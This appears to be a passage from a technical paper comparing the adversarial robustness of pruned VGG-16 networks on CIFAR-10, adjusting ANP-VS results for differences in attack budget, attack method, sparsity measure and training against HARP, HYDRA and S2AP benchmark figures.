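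The budget was slightly smaller, at 0.03 instead of 8/255 (0.0314). Madaan and colleagues measured the beta-Bernoulli version at several budgets, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 0.8 points for each 0.001 increase in budget. The difference in budget therefore accounts for about one point of accuracy. The difference in attack probably matters more, since they used PGD with a fixed step size.

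The benchmark also measures sparsity differently. The 77% reported for the bottleneck version on CIFAR-10 is a share of units, but the network kept only about 4% of its weights, which puts it between the benchmark's 95% and 99% levels for single weights. The filter results are not directly comparable either, because the benchmark fixes in advance the share of filters removed, while in ANP-VS that share depends on the penalty.

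Training also differed. ANP-VS starts from an ordinary network and makes it robust while pruning it, whereas HARP, HYDRA and the ADMM method start from a robust one. Madaan and colleagues also trained on both clean and adversarial images. This may explain why even their unpruned VGG-16 had 87.50% clean accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 74.65% to 80.18% for the unpruned VGG-16s in the benchmark.

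The network closest in size to ANP-VS (VIB) is the VGG-16 that HARP and S2AP reduced 4-fold, since the layer widths of ANP-VS (VIB) imply about the same saving in operations. HARP with S2AP scored 48.18% under AutoAttack, and ANP-VS (VIB) scored 53.41% under PGD. Subtracting one point for the budget and between 1.7 and 6.4 for the attack, as in the benchmark's comparisons, would leave ANP-VS (VIB) with 46% to 51%. The HARP with S2AP score falls within that range, so the comparison doesn't show which network is more robust. The true figure for ANP-VS (VIB) could also be lower, because the PGD attack in its tests was too weak to defeat even an undefended network completely.
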